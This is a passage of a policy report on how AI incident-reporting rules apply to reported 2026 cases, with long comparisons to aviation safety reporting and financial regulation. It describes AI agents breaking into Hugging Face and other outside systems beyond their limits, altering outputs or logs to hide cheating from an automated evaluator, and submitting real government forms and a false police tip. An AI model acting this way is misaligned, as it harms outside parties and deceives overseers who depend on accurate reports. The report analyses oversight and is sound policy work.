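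Older laws do not close the gap. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and in these cases no person at the developer intended the access. Data-protection laws require notice of many breaches, but they generally place the main duty on the organisation that held the personal data, which can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. In most of the cases, the agents also do not seem to have exposed personal data.

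### Control incidents and near misses

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published ten key practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. The document uses "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "AI". A recent executive order directs agencies to use the new term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

The agencies define a control incident as significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. The limits may be implicit, according to National Law Review. The definition doesn't require harm, and Hoefer notes that an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. If an agent made an unauthorised one-dollar payment to its operator's supplier, that could qualify if it was significant as a breach of control. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial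 transactions, messages to outsiders and the movement of physical machinery.

A control incident also differs from a cybersecurity incident under existing federal rules. A cybersecurity incident is an attack on a computer system or its information, whereas in a control incident the AI system itself causes the problem. One event can be both, as when an AI agent leaves its test environment and breaks into another company's systems.

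The practices also cover near misses. Suppose an agent finds a working password for a live payment system during a test and completes its task without using it. The agent has broken no rule, but the operator has learned that the test environment contains something dangerous. None of the laws in the table above would require the operator to report this.

Three of the ten practices concern reporting. The operator should tell everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those whose systems it used only to reach its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with them. It should meet any legal duty to notify the authorities, then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to a centre at NIST and another at the NSA, explaining what the agent did and why. The agencies also encourage operators to publish accounts of what happened.

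The practices are voluntary, but National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct and their definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. If so, a developer that did not disclose an incident might later have to explain to a court why it departed from official guidance. NIST is also preparing to revise its general guidance on incident response, and MeriTalk reports that a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. That would extend the approach beyond training and testing to products in use.

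### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. In its first public act, on 9 October, the Force responded to Anthropic's disclosures by telling all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities, repair the harm and prevent such incidents from happening again, and said that the process was "not optional".

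PJ Media observes that the statement named no penalty for a company that failed to report. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that members discussed no new laws or rules at the task force's first formal meeting, on 15 October. They assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the defence department, to build a system for laboratories to warn the government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The system would cover more than the key practices do, because a jailbreak is the work of a person and doesn't count as a control incident.

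Two days after that meeting, Clayton said that companies were responsible for what their products did. But MeriTalk also reports that the task force was still considering whether to make reporting mandatory, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that reporting was not optional. The statement of 9 October most likely expressed what the government expects and created no legal duty. Large developers may still comply, because they have many reasons to stay on good terms with the White House, but a smaller or foreign company has less to lose by ignoring the statement.

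The task force has 120 days to make recommendations. MeriTalk mentions this period alongside the task force's founding on 4 October, while Stan counts from the adoption of the charter on 15 October. The deadline therefore falls between 1 and 12 February 2027, depending on the start date.

### Hugging Face and the visa forms under each definition

The next table applies the main definitions to one severe case and one mild case. It shows only whether each event fits the wording of each definition, because some of the rules did not exist when the events happened.

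| Definition | Hugging Face | Visa forms |
|---|---|---|
| "Critical safety incident" in the state laws | Outside, according to California officials | Outside |
| "Serious incident" in the text of the EU AI Act | Probably outside | Outside |
| "Serious incident" as the Commission's guidance reads it | Inside | Outside |
| "Control incident" in the US key practices | Inside | Probably inside |
| "Incident" in the Super Intelligence Force's statement | Inside | Inside |

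The Hugging Face incident falls outside California's definition mainly because nobody was hurt and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion. GovAI reports that state officials considered it below the threshold for mandatory reporting. The provision on deception comes closest to covering it. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to alter their outputs or logs to hide their cheating from the automated evaluator, in a test that was not designed to provoke deception. A regulator could argue that a large group of agents that breaks into another company and conceals what it did shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. But the law leaves the initial judgement to the developer, who has an obvious interest in concluding that the risk hasn't changed much.

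In Europe, the question is whether a break-in is a serious incident in itself. The break-in killed or injured nobody and didn't disrupt critical infrastructure, and Fischer and Presta think the Act arguably doesn't cover it. One could reply that stolen code and a compromised production system are serious harm to property, particularly for a company whose business is hosting other people's software. This argument is unnecessary under the Commission's guidance, which counts the breach itself as a serious incident.

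The AI Act's scope is a further difficulty, because it largely exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and OpenAI attributes most of the attack to a prototype that it never intended to release. The exemption probably doesn't settle whether the attack had to be reported, because GPT-5.6 Sol took part too and the agents acted well beyond the laboratory. Still, a law that mainly covers products on the market is poorly suited to incidents that happen before release.

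OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, which the press was reporting by mid-October. On 30 November Fischer and Presta still found it unclear whether OpenAI had been obliged to report at all. That has to be settled first, since the AI Office can hardly punish an inadequate report if no report was due. The timing also complicates the case, because the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026, after the intrusion and OpenAI's first public statement but before its full technical report. A decision either way would settle a good deal for other developers.

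Under the key practices, the Hugging Face case was clearly a control incident. OpenAI had set a boundary, its agents crossed it without instruction, and the result was significant. Anthropic's intrusions are harder to classify because the company had told its models to break into a target and the prompts set no limits on where to look. The models were arguably following instructions in a badly prepared exercise. But the definition of a control incident includes implicit policies, and no reasonable reader of those prompts would infer permission to attack a real company. On that reading, Anthropic's intrusions were also control incidents.

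The visa forms caused no injury, damage or disruption that would count under any of the laws. The State Department processed none of the applications and reported no intrusion into its systems, so this was not a cybersecurity incident either. Hoefer thinks the episode closely resembles a control incident, because the model had instructions to work on a practice form but entered a real government process. It is unclear, though, whether 20 incomplete forms are "significant". If they aren't, the episode looks like a near miss, because complete forms might have entered the queue with those of real applicants.

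The police tip raises a similar doubt about whether the model disobeyed its instructions. According to The Business Times, Anthropic had told the model not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but had not explicitly barred it from submitting forms, so the model broke an implicit rule at most. Operators will probably have to write their instructions more carefully if they want it to be clear whether an incident meets the agencies' definition.

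Both cases are therefore covered by rules that carry no penalty, but probably not by any binding rule. Legislators had a reasonable motive for setting a high threshold, since a state office that received a report of every stray web form would have little time for real emergencies, and each report takes the company effort to prepare. Hoefer adds that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what the company knew and when. But a high threshold also excludes cases such as Hugging Face, which few people would call trivial. The size of the damage is a poor guide to how much people can learn from an event, because the same failure of control might lead to a blocked form one time and a stolen database another.

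### Deadlines cannot help before detection

Even a broader definition would have changed less than one might expect, because the deadlines start only when the developer discovers an incident, and in several cases most of the delay came before then. Anthropic took 72 days to detect the Philadelphia tip and another nine to tell the police. If the same deadlines had applied to that notice, they would not have covered the first 72 days. The other nine would have met California's 15-day limit but missed New York's 72-hour limit by six days.

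The pattern was similar for the intrusions that Anthropic found in July. It notified the affected organisations three days after finding them, but the earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months, and the January intrusion for about seven months. A reporting deadline would have made more difference in the Australian case, because OpenAI knew of the breach for about a month before it told the government. Even there, roughly two months had passed before OpenAI discovered the breach.

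A rule of this kind also gives developers little incentive to look for incidents, because a search will turn up things they must then disclose, and they cannot miss a deadline if they never search. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts anyway, and most of what it found was embarrassing. The headlines that followed might persuade a less careful competitor not to search.

It can also be unclear when a company has discovered an incident. An internal team at OpenAI saw suspicious activity in late May, and responders saw more in June and early July. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another at the time. If discovery means that any employee has seen a warning sign, OpenAI was weeks late in reporting the wider loss of control. If it means that the company understands its agents have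 broken into someone else's systems, OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day of discovery. The first definition would produce many false alarms, and the second would reward slow internal communication.

Outsiders struggled to establish such facts afterwards. Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, and whether the company had disclosed earlier events to any government body. In September he complained that it had answered neither question, but as a single member of Congress he could not compel it to reply.

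### Australia's response

Australia's government ordered an urgent review after the Medicare incident and has accepted all 18 recommendations. According to UA.News, Albanese said work had begun and the country would get a new AI safety regulator. The review recommended that the government consider mandatory notification within set time limits, so accepting the recommendation commits it only to considering such a duty. The duty could cover misbehaviour by a model as well as cyber incidents involving autonomous agents.

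The government will also consider six general obligations for AI companies. These include giving prompt notice of incidents, maintaining safety controls throughout development and deployment, managing serious risks, giving independent assessors access, and publishing safety frameworks. Because the controls would apply during development, they could cover the tests in which most of the 2026 incidents began.

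One recommendation goes further than anything in the American or European laws described above. Under it, the Attorney-General's Department, the federal police and the Department of Home Affairs would examine a new criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. A developer could commit the offence if its model carried out harmful acts that the developer had not taken reasonable steps to stop. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone intended the break-in, a requirement that is the obstacle under the American hacking law. But the offence would also give companies a stronger reason to say as little as possible after an incident, unless the law protected what they reported.

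## How did aviation learn to share its failures?

After a crash in 1974, American aviation began to protect people who report their own mistakes. Six weeks before the crash, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and landed safely, but that airline had warned only its own pilots.

### The warning that did not reach TWA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending through bad weather towards Dulles airport, near Washington. The controller cleared it for the approach while it was still about 44 nautical miles from the radio beacon that guides aircraft in. The captain took the clearance to mean he could descend immediately to 1,800 feet. He noticed that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for one stretch of the route, discussed this with his crew, and decided the clearance allowed him to go lower. The aircraft hit a mountain at about 1,675 feet. All 92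 people on board died, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reported in November 1975 that another airline had started a programme in January 1974 that let pilots report safety problems anonymously and without punishment. In October 1974, one of that airline's crews reported that they had descended to 1,800 feet about 25 nautical miles from the beacon, long before it was safe. They had realised their mistake only after landing. Their captain had understood the clearance exactly as the TWA captain later did.

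The airline's representative spoke to the Dulles tower about the report and came away believing that controllers would handle the approach more carefully in future. The airline also asked several of its pilots to read the chart, and all of them read it correctly. It therefore saw no need to recommend anything to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and also runs air traffic control. It sent its own crews a notice that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them responsible for their own altitude, but there was no system for passing such a notice to other airlines. The FAA also had no formal way for pilots or controllers to report unsafe flight procedures around airports, and witnesses told the NTSB that people kept quiet because they feared punishment.

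The missing channel is only part of the explanation, because the FAA had already heard about the problem. The US Air Force had questioned the procedures in 1967, and TWA had written to the FAA in July 1970, calling the situation potentially disastrous. The FAA sent its staff a cautionary notice that December but cancelled it less than six months later. In its findings, the NTSB criticised the FAA for not responding to these long-standing concerns. A reporting system would have given the FAA one more warning when it had not resolved the earlier ones. But it could also have warned TWA's pilots directly, and they could have acted without waiting for the FAA.

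### A reporting system outside the regulator

The FAA set up a reporting programme in the spring of 1975. It soon decided that more people would come forward if they reported to NASA, which had no power to punish them. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The current rules are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). Anyone may report, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and passengers.

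Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs 500 feet above her assigned altitude. She has ten days to report the error to NASA, counted from when it happened or from when she should have become aware of it. NASA will not give the FAA her report, and the FAA may not use it in a case against her. If the FAA learns of the error another way, such as from radar, it can still investigate and record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she can prove that she reported in time. As proof, NASA stamps the part of the form that carries her name and returns it to her without keeping a copy.

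The protection applies only if the error was inadvertent and the FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years. It excludes crimes, accidents and conduct that shows a lack of competence. NASA sends reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, and reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, with her name on them. Air traffic controllers have a separate programme with its own terms.

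NASA's analysts read each report, contact the reporter if something is unclear, and remove whatever could identify the people involved. If a report points to a hazard that someone could fix, NASA sends an alert to the airport, manufacturer or authority concerned, but it can't order them to act. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), ASRS has received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Other reports go into a public database, research studies and a monthly newsletter.

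ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. A change in the number of reports doesn't by itself show whether flying has become safer or more dangerous. At a smaller scheme described in ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), monthly reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The review suggests several possible reasons, including better weather, safer flying and a drop in people's willingness to report.

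### Investigators who cannot give orders

Accident investigations follow Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, an international standard maintained by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The country where the accident happened normally leads. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, may take part. Courts and regulators can still hold people responsible, but in separate proceedings. In the United States, someone who sues for damages after a crash cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's report as evidence.

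Annex 13 also recommends a final report within twelve months where possible (Wood, 2026, *NTSB Final Report*). Because some hazards are urgent, investigators may issue recommendations before they finish their work.

Since 1975, the NTSB has been independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. It can therefore criticise the FAA freely, but it can only recommend changes. In 2025 it issued 131 new recommendations across all forms of transport, according to its *2025 Annual Report to Congress*.

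The response to a recommendation can be very fast or very slow. After a helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, the NTSB urgently recommended on 11 March that the FAA close part of a helicopter route at certain times. Three days later, the FAA removed that part of the route from its charts altogether. The NTSB has had less success with ADS-B In, a technology that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft. It called for wider use after a 2019 collision in Alaska, and in November 2024 the FAA replied that its existing requirements were adequate. In a simulation of the Washington collision, ADS-B In would have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact, compared with about 20 seconds for their existing equipment. In February 2026, the NTSB (2026) told Congress that a bill responding to the Washington collision still did not fully require the technology.

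The regulator can ignore the NTSB's recommendations. If the NTSB wrote the rules itself, though, it would later have to investigate accidents that those rules had failed to prevent. It would also have to weigh the cost of every proposal, which could make it less frank about what would be safest. Leaving the rules to others works well when they are willing to act, which is much more likely when a disaster has drawn public attention.

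### Pooled flight data

Investigators usually arrive after a serious event. To find risks earlier, the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in the late 1990s. Since 2007 the team has worked with ASIAS, a shared data programme to which airlines voluntarily contribute flight-recorder data and their pilots' reports. The team chooses a risk, such as aircraft that approach the runway too fast, and agrees on measures to reduce it. Analysts then use the pooled data to check whether the measures are working. The US road safety agency reported that the airlines in ASIAS represented 99% of the country's commercial airline operations (NHTSA, 2016).

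Joining is voluntary, but the FAA expects airlines to act on the results. According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*, inspectors check that each airline has considered the risks that the team and ASIAS identify, and they may watch an airline more closely if it hasn't. This oversight addresses a weakness of ordinary information sharing, in which a company can receive a warning and do nothing.

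### How much of the improvement came from reporting?

Flying has become much safer. The FAA says the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Worldwide, the fatal accident rate fell by about 37%, from one for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025, according to airline industry figures in Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024*. The rate varies a good deal from year to year because fatal accidents are so rare. In 2025 there were eight in 38.7 million flights, or one for every 4.8 million.

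None of these figures isolates the effect of reporting. Accident rates were already falling before ASRS existed, as jets replaced older aircraft and navigation improved. TWA 514 also led to several changes. In December 1974 the FAA ordered airlines to fit large aircraft with equipment that warns crews when they are too close to the ground, and it later clarified for controllers and pilots what an approach clearance means. If similar crashes became less common afterwards, any of these changes could explain it.

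NASA credits ASRS with a role in several well-known improvements, including crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and question one another, and a 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight. NASA has an interest in these claims, but it also concedes that nobody can count the accidents that ASRS prevented. Its examples suggest that reporting, training and equipment improved safety together, since reports can show where the danger is, but someone then has to change the training or the aircraft. Reporting probably deserves a substantial share of the credit for identifying what to fix, and much less for avoiding accidents that better engines or navigation would have prevented anyway.

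### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor caused flight software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA had delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing employees acting on the agency's behalf. During development, Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful without key FAA officials knowing. The FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

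The FAA had good reasons to delegate. A manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft best, the agency could not employ enough specialists to repeat all their work, and it had delegated such work for decades while accident rates fell. But delegation depends on the manufacturer telling the regulator about important changes, and Boeing was under commercial pressure to avoid changes that would require costly new pilot training.

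Reporting did not make up for the weak certification. The evening before the first crash, a different crew had experienced the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely. Indonesia's investigators found that the crew's written report left out important details, and the airline flew the aircraft again the next morning. Nobody had told the pilots that MCAS existed, so they could hardly have named it in their report.

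Within ten days of the crash, Boeing and the FAA had told airlines how pilots should respond to the fault. The information spread far faster than in 1974, but the aircraft kept flying with the same software. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The second crash came three months later. The FAA grounded the aircraft only after most other major regulators had done so. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020.

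### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet that was landing at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The helicopter's route passed beneath the approach to one of the runways, and a helicopter at the route's maximum altitude could be as little as 75 feet below a landing aircraft.

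The NTSB's chairwoman, Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, reproduces the analysis from the board's final report. It shows that several systems had recorded the danger:

| Record | Period | Close encounters near the airport | Use before the collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to their airlines | February 2020 – October 2024 | 85 reports that involved helicopters and aeroplanes | Airlines reviewed their own pilots' reports |
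| Cockpit collision-avoidance alerts, picked up on the ground | April 2023 – March 2025 | About 15 a month | ASIAS could obtain them but did not actively monitor them |
| Automatic risk detection | October 2021 – December 2024 | About 390 a month within one nautical mile and 400 feet of altitude | ASIAS could obtain them but did not actively monitor them |
| Radar tracks | January 2018 – February 2025 | 348 within 500 feet | The FAA had not used them to count close encounters |

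Most of the 390 monthly encounters were probably legal and harmless, because pilots near the airport routinely took responsibility for keeping clear of aircraft they could see. This made the dangerous ones hard to pick out. The FAA's automatic system produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classified none of the events as near midair collisions. The NTSB has recommended an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database of such encounters.

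After a helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in 2013, a group of tower controllers suggested moving or removing the section of the route where the 2025 collision later happened. The FAA did not adopt the idea, and members recalled receiving no explanation from senior managers. The group then asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because it used that term only for ground hazards.

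Information also didn't reach the helicopter operators. An airliner's collision-avoidance system could warn its pilots about a helicopter without the helicopter's crew knowing. When one operator learned that its helicopters had been setting off these alerts, it changed its procedures. The Army did not take part in ASIAS and had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data, so it didn't know how often they flew above the route's maximum altitude.

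The FAA already had enough evidence to recognise the danger before the 2025 collision, so fear of punishment is not the main explanation this time. Tower staff filed 520 reports through the controllers' own programme between 2011 and 2023, and controllers said they felt comfortable using it. Some FAA employees did fear retaliation for raising concerns, and one specialist would speak to investigators only after she had retired. AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026) reports that the board's statement of probable cause began with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway approach. Nobody with the power to move the route acted on the warnings, whereas the main failure in 1974 was that a warning did not reach the people who needed it.

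### Which of aviation's conditions hold for AI?

Several proposals would create versions of ASRS or the NTSB for AI, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) supports systems for reporting harm from AI. How well these systems would work depends partly on whether AI shares the conditions that helped aviation.

Pilots can usually recognise a reportable event because, for example, instruments indicate when an aircraft leaves its assigned altitude. Even so, the Washington collision shows that aviation had trouble deciding which close encounters mattered. By contrast, an AI agent's limits are often vague or unwritten, as Anthropic found when its model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. AI developers have the advantage that they can often record everything an agent writes and does, but someone still has to search those records, and companies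 that run open-weight models may not keep them.

Airlines also fly the same types of aircraft to the same airports, so many crews can learn from one crew's mistake. Companies that build products on the same AI model are in a similar position. Lessons also carry over partly between different models, which often make the same errors. But a lesson about a model may not last as long, because a developer may replace or change the model within months, while an airliner can stay in service for 25 years. Lessons about test environments, permissions and monitoring should last longer than lessons about how one model behaves.

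Pilots value the ASRS waiver because the FAA can suspend their licences. AI engineers have no such licence, so a regulator cannot offer them the same protection. They are more likely to worry about their jobs, while their companies worry about fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. A safe harbour for AI, meaning a legal promise not to use an honest report to punish the reporter, would therefore have to protect companies as well as individuals. That is harder to justify to the public, because a company can profit from taking a risk, whereas a pilot gains nothing by misreading a chart.

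Pilots trust NASA because it cannot punish them and, according to the FAA, has never broken the confidentiality of ASRS. NIST, which helps to run the voluntary US scheme for AI control incidents, is in a similar position because it doesn't regulate AI companies. Some companies may be less willing to confide in the NSA, which also receives the scheme's reports, because it is an intelligence agency. Anonymity is a bigger problem, because NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, but only a few companies train the most advanced models, and the details of a serious incident could easily reveal which one was involved. Confidential reporting is therefore more realistic for the many companies that deploy AI, and for individual employees, than for the largest developers.

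## How does finance protect the system as well as the bank?

Aviation mostly improves safety by finding faults and warning others about them. Finance also needs another kind of protection, because a banking system can collapse even if every bank follows sensible rules.

### Ten prudent banks

Suppose ten banks each own $100 billion of the same bonds. Each funded them with $95 billion borrowed mostly from depositors and $5 billion of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. As a precaution, each bank keeps the value of its bonds at or below 20 times its capital. Suppose other investors will buy more bonds only at a discount, so the price falls by 1% for every $190 billion the banks sell.

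Bad news then lowers the price by 1%. Each bank loses $1 billion, leaving it with $99 billion of bonds and $4 billion of capital. It is now allowed to hold only $80 billion of bonds, so it sells $19 billion and repays some of its debt. If one bank did this alone, it would lower the price by only 0.1%, and its capital would settle at about $3.9 billion. But all ten banks sell, so the price falls by another 1% and they have to sell again. For simplicity, each round of sales in the table goes through before the price moves.

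| | Fall in price | Each bank's capital afterwards | Each bank's next sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad news | 1.0% | $4.0 billion | $19.0 billion |
| After the first sales | 1.0% | $3.2 billion | $15.2 billion |
| After the second sales | 0.8% | $2.7 billion | $9.7 billion |
| After the third sales | 0.5% | $2.4 billion | $5.2 billion |
| Once the selling has died away | 3.8% in total | $2.2 billion | None |

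Each bank ends up losing $2.8 billion, although the bad news cost it only $1 billion. An inspector at any of them would have approved of the sales, because they brought the bank back within its limit. If each bank had started with $6 billion of capital, it would have had $5 billion left to support $99 billion of bonds, and no bank would have had to sell.

### How regulators came to look at the whole system

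In a speech in September 2000, Andrew Crockett, then head of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, distinguished microprudential from macroprudential aims. He described the macroprudential aim as limiting the cost to the economy when a large part of the system gets into trouble, and pointed out that an action can be reasonable for one institution and harmful when all of them take it.

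Claudio Borio, also at the BIS, developed the distinction in a 2003 paper. In the microprudential view, risk comes from outside the bank, so it doesn't matter whether other banks own the same assets. In the macroprudential view, shared exposures matter a great deal because the banks' own behaviour creates part of the risk, as in the example above. A macroprudential regulator therefore starts with the losses the whole system could bear and works down to each bank's share. Borio also drew attention to timing, because banks tend to lend freely in a boom and cut back together in a slump.

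These ideas had been available for most of a decade by the crisis of 2008, but few regulators had acted on them. The crisis led the G20 governments to set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009 to coordinate financial authorities across borders. Basel III, the 2010 agreement on bank capital, added requirements aimed at the whole system, and the EU's European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) began work in 2011.

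### Stress tests

In a stress test, a supervisor describes a severe recession or market fall and works out whether each bank would have enough capital left. In 2009 the US Federal Reserve tested the 19 largest American banks and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion between them.

An ordinary stress test applies one scenario to every bank, but it largely misses the chain of sales in the table because it doesn't feed the banks' reactions back into prices. The Bank of England tried to capture those reactions in an exercise it completed in November 2024. About 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms described what they would do in a market shock. The Bank estimated how their combined actions would move prices, then asked the firms again. Some funds were counting on loans that the banks did not intend to make, which neither side could have learned by testing itself.

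The exercise relied on firms to predict their own behaviour honestly, and they may act differently in a real panic. It was still an easy way to discover incompatible plans.

### Buffers that authorities can release

The countercyclical capital buffer is extra capital that national authorities can require banks to hold when credit is growing dangerously fast. It normally ranges from zero to 2.5% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. In a downturn, the authorities release the buffer so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. In March 2020, for example, the Bank of England cut the UK buffer from 1% to zero and estimated that this could support up to £190 billion of lending.

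The best evidence for such buffers comes from Spain, which from 2000 made its banks set money aside in good years for losses in bad ones. Jiménez and colleagues (2017) compared loans to the same firms from banks with larger and smaller buffers. When the crisis came, each extra percentage point of buffer raised the supply of credit to firms by about nine percentage points, and the firms kept more of their workers. But the buffers were far smaller than the banks' losses on property loans, so Spain's banks still needed European rescue money in 2012.

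Banks may also hesitate to use a buffer. Couaillier and colleagues (2022) found that euro-area banks with little capital above their buffers lent less during the pandemic than other banks, even though supervisors had encouraged them to use the buffers. A bank that fears its investors' reaction may treat the buffer as a minimum, and it will then sell assets or refuse loans as the ten banks did.

Evidence from many countries is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Cerutti, Claessens and Laeven (2017) examined macroprudential measures in 119 countries between 2000 and 2013. Countries that used these measures more had slower credit growth, particularly in lending to households. The link was weaker in rich, financially open economies, and some borrowers seem to have turned to foreign lenders. Governments often tighten these rules because credit is already growing fast, which makes their effect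 hard to isolate.

### Surcharges and delta-CoVaR

The largest international banks must hold additional capital equal to between 1% and 3.5% of their risk-weighted assets. Regulators set this surcharge using a score that covers a bank's size, its links with other institutions, its complexity, its cross-border business and how easily others could replace its services. The surcharge makes the bank less likely to fail and gives it a reason to become less important to the system.

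Researchers have proposed measuring a bank's contribution to system risk more directly, from market prices. The best-known measure is delta-CoVaR, by the economists Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier (2016). It builds on value at risk (VaR), a loss that a bank should exceed only rarely. A bank with a weekly 99% VaR of $2 billion, for instance, should lose more than that in only one week in a hundred. CoVaR is the VaR of the whole system, given the condition of one bank. Delta-CoVaR is the difference between two such figures:

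ΔCoVaR of bank i = CoVaR of the system when bank i is at its VaR − CoVaR of the system when bank i is at its median

Delta-CoVaR measures how much worse the system's bad outcomes are when a particular bank is in distress than when it is in its ordinary state. Suppose the system's 99% VaR is $50 billion when Bank A is in its ordinary state and $80 billion when it is in distress, so Bank A's delta-CoVaR is $30 billion. Bank B might have the same VaR as Bank A but a delta-CoVaR of only $5 billion, because it is rarely in distress at the same time as other banks. Adrian and Brunnermeier found only a loose link between the two measures across institutions, so a regulator who looked at VaR alone would often focus on the wrong banks.

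Delta-CoVaR doesn't prove that a bank causes the system's losses, since both may suffer from the same recession. It also depends on past prices, which can look reassuring late in a boom.

The surcharges have a mixed record. Studies in Europe found that some large banks shrank certain activities at the end of the year, when regulators measured their scores, and expanded them again afterwards. Capital also protects a bank only against losses and can't by itself restore confidence in its management. Credit Suisse was subject to a surcharge and reported capital well above its requirements at the end of 2022, but its customers withdrew their money anyway, and in March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged a rescue by UBS.

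### Trading halts and the Chinese failure of 2016

A trading halt, or circuit breaker, stops trading when prices move too far. In the United States, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 share index normally stops the whole market for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it again, and a fall of 20% closes it for the day. The pause gives investors time to learn what has happened and arrange money, and gives buyers time to appear. The market reached the 7% limit on four days in March 2020 but did not reach the 13% limit on any of them.

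China introduced its own market-wide halt on 1 January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index fell by 5% on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and the fall reached 7% about seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January the market closed after roughly a quarter of an hour of trading. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

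The two limits were too close together. Once the index had fallen by 5%, an investor who wanted to sell had to do so before it fell another two percentage points, or wait until the next day. Other investors knew this too, so the approaching halt caused some of the selling that triggered it. Traders call this the magnet effect, and the Chinese regulator accepted that it had contributed to the decline. Investors were also worried about the currency and the economy, and prices fell further later in the month without the halt, so it did not cause the whole decline.

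The wider evidence mostly supports trading halts. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) cite research finding that halts reduce volatility once they take effect, but also that volatility rises sharply as prices approach the limit. They also warn that a badly designed halt could push trading to other countries.

### Oversight of technology suppliers

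Many financial firms may depend on the same technology company, a risk that capital rules handle badly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, addresses this risk. Each firm must keep a register of its technology contracts and make it available to its supervisor. The EU's banking, insurance and securities markets authorities combine the registers and decide which suppliers are critical, based on how widely a failure would spread and how easily customers could switch.

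The authorities' first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It included no company whose main business is training AI models. If a bank uses a developer's model through a listed cloud service, the authorities can question the cloud company, but they can't directly oversee the developer unless they designate it too.

One of the three authorities leads oversight of each critical supplier. It can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. If a supplier withholds information, the authority can charge it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. But the authority can't order the supplier to follow a recommendation. If the supplier refuses, the authorities can publicise the refusal and, as a last resort, national supervisors can make banks stop using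 the service. That threat is least credible against the most important suppliers, because their customers have no alternative. DORA is too new for anyone to know whether it has prevented a serious failure.

### What financial authorities say about AI

Cecchetti and colleagues wrote their report for the ESRB's scientific committee, which published it in December 2025. They compared eleven existing features of AI with five sources of systemic risk, in the financial sense of the term:

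- Banks can owe money at short notice while owning assets that are hard to sell.
- Many institutions can be exposed to the same shock.
- Institutions can be linked in ways that nobody fully understands.
- A critical service can have too few suppliers.
- Heavy borrowing can magnify booms and slumps.

The difficulty of monitoring AI could worsen all five kinds of risk, while the small number of AI providers and the similarity of their models could each worsen four. These counts don't measure how serious the effects would be, and they rest on the report's judgement. Still, they fit the evidence that models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

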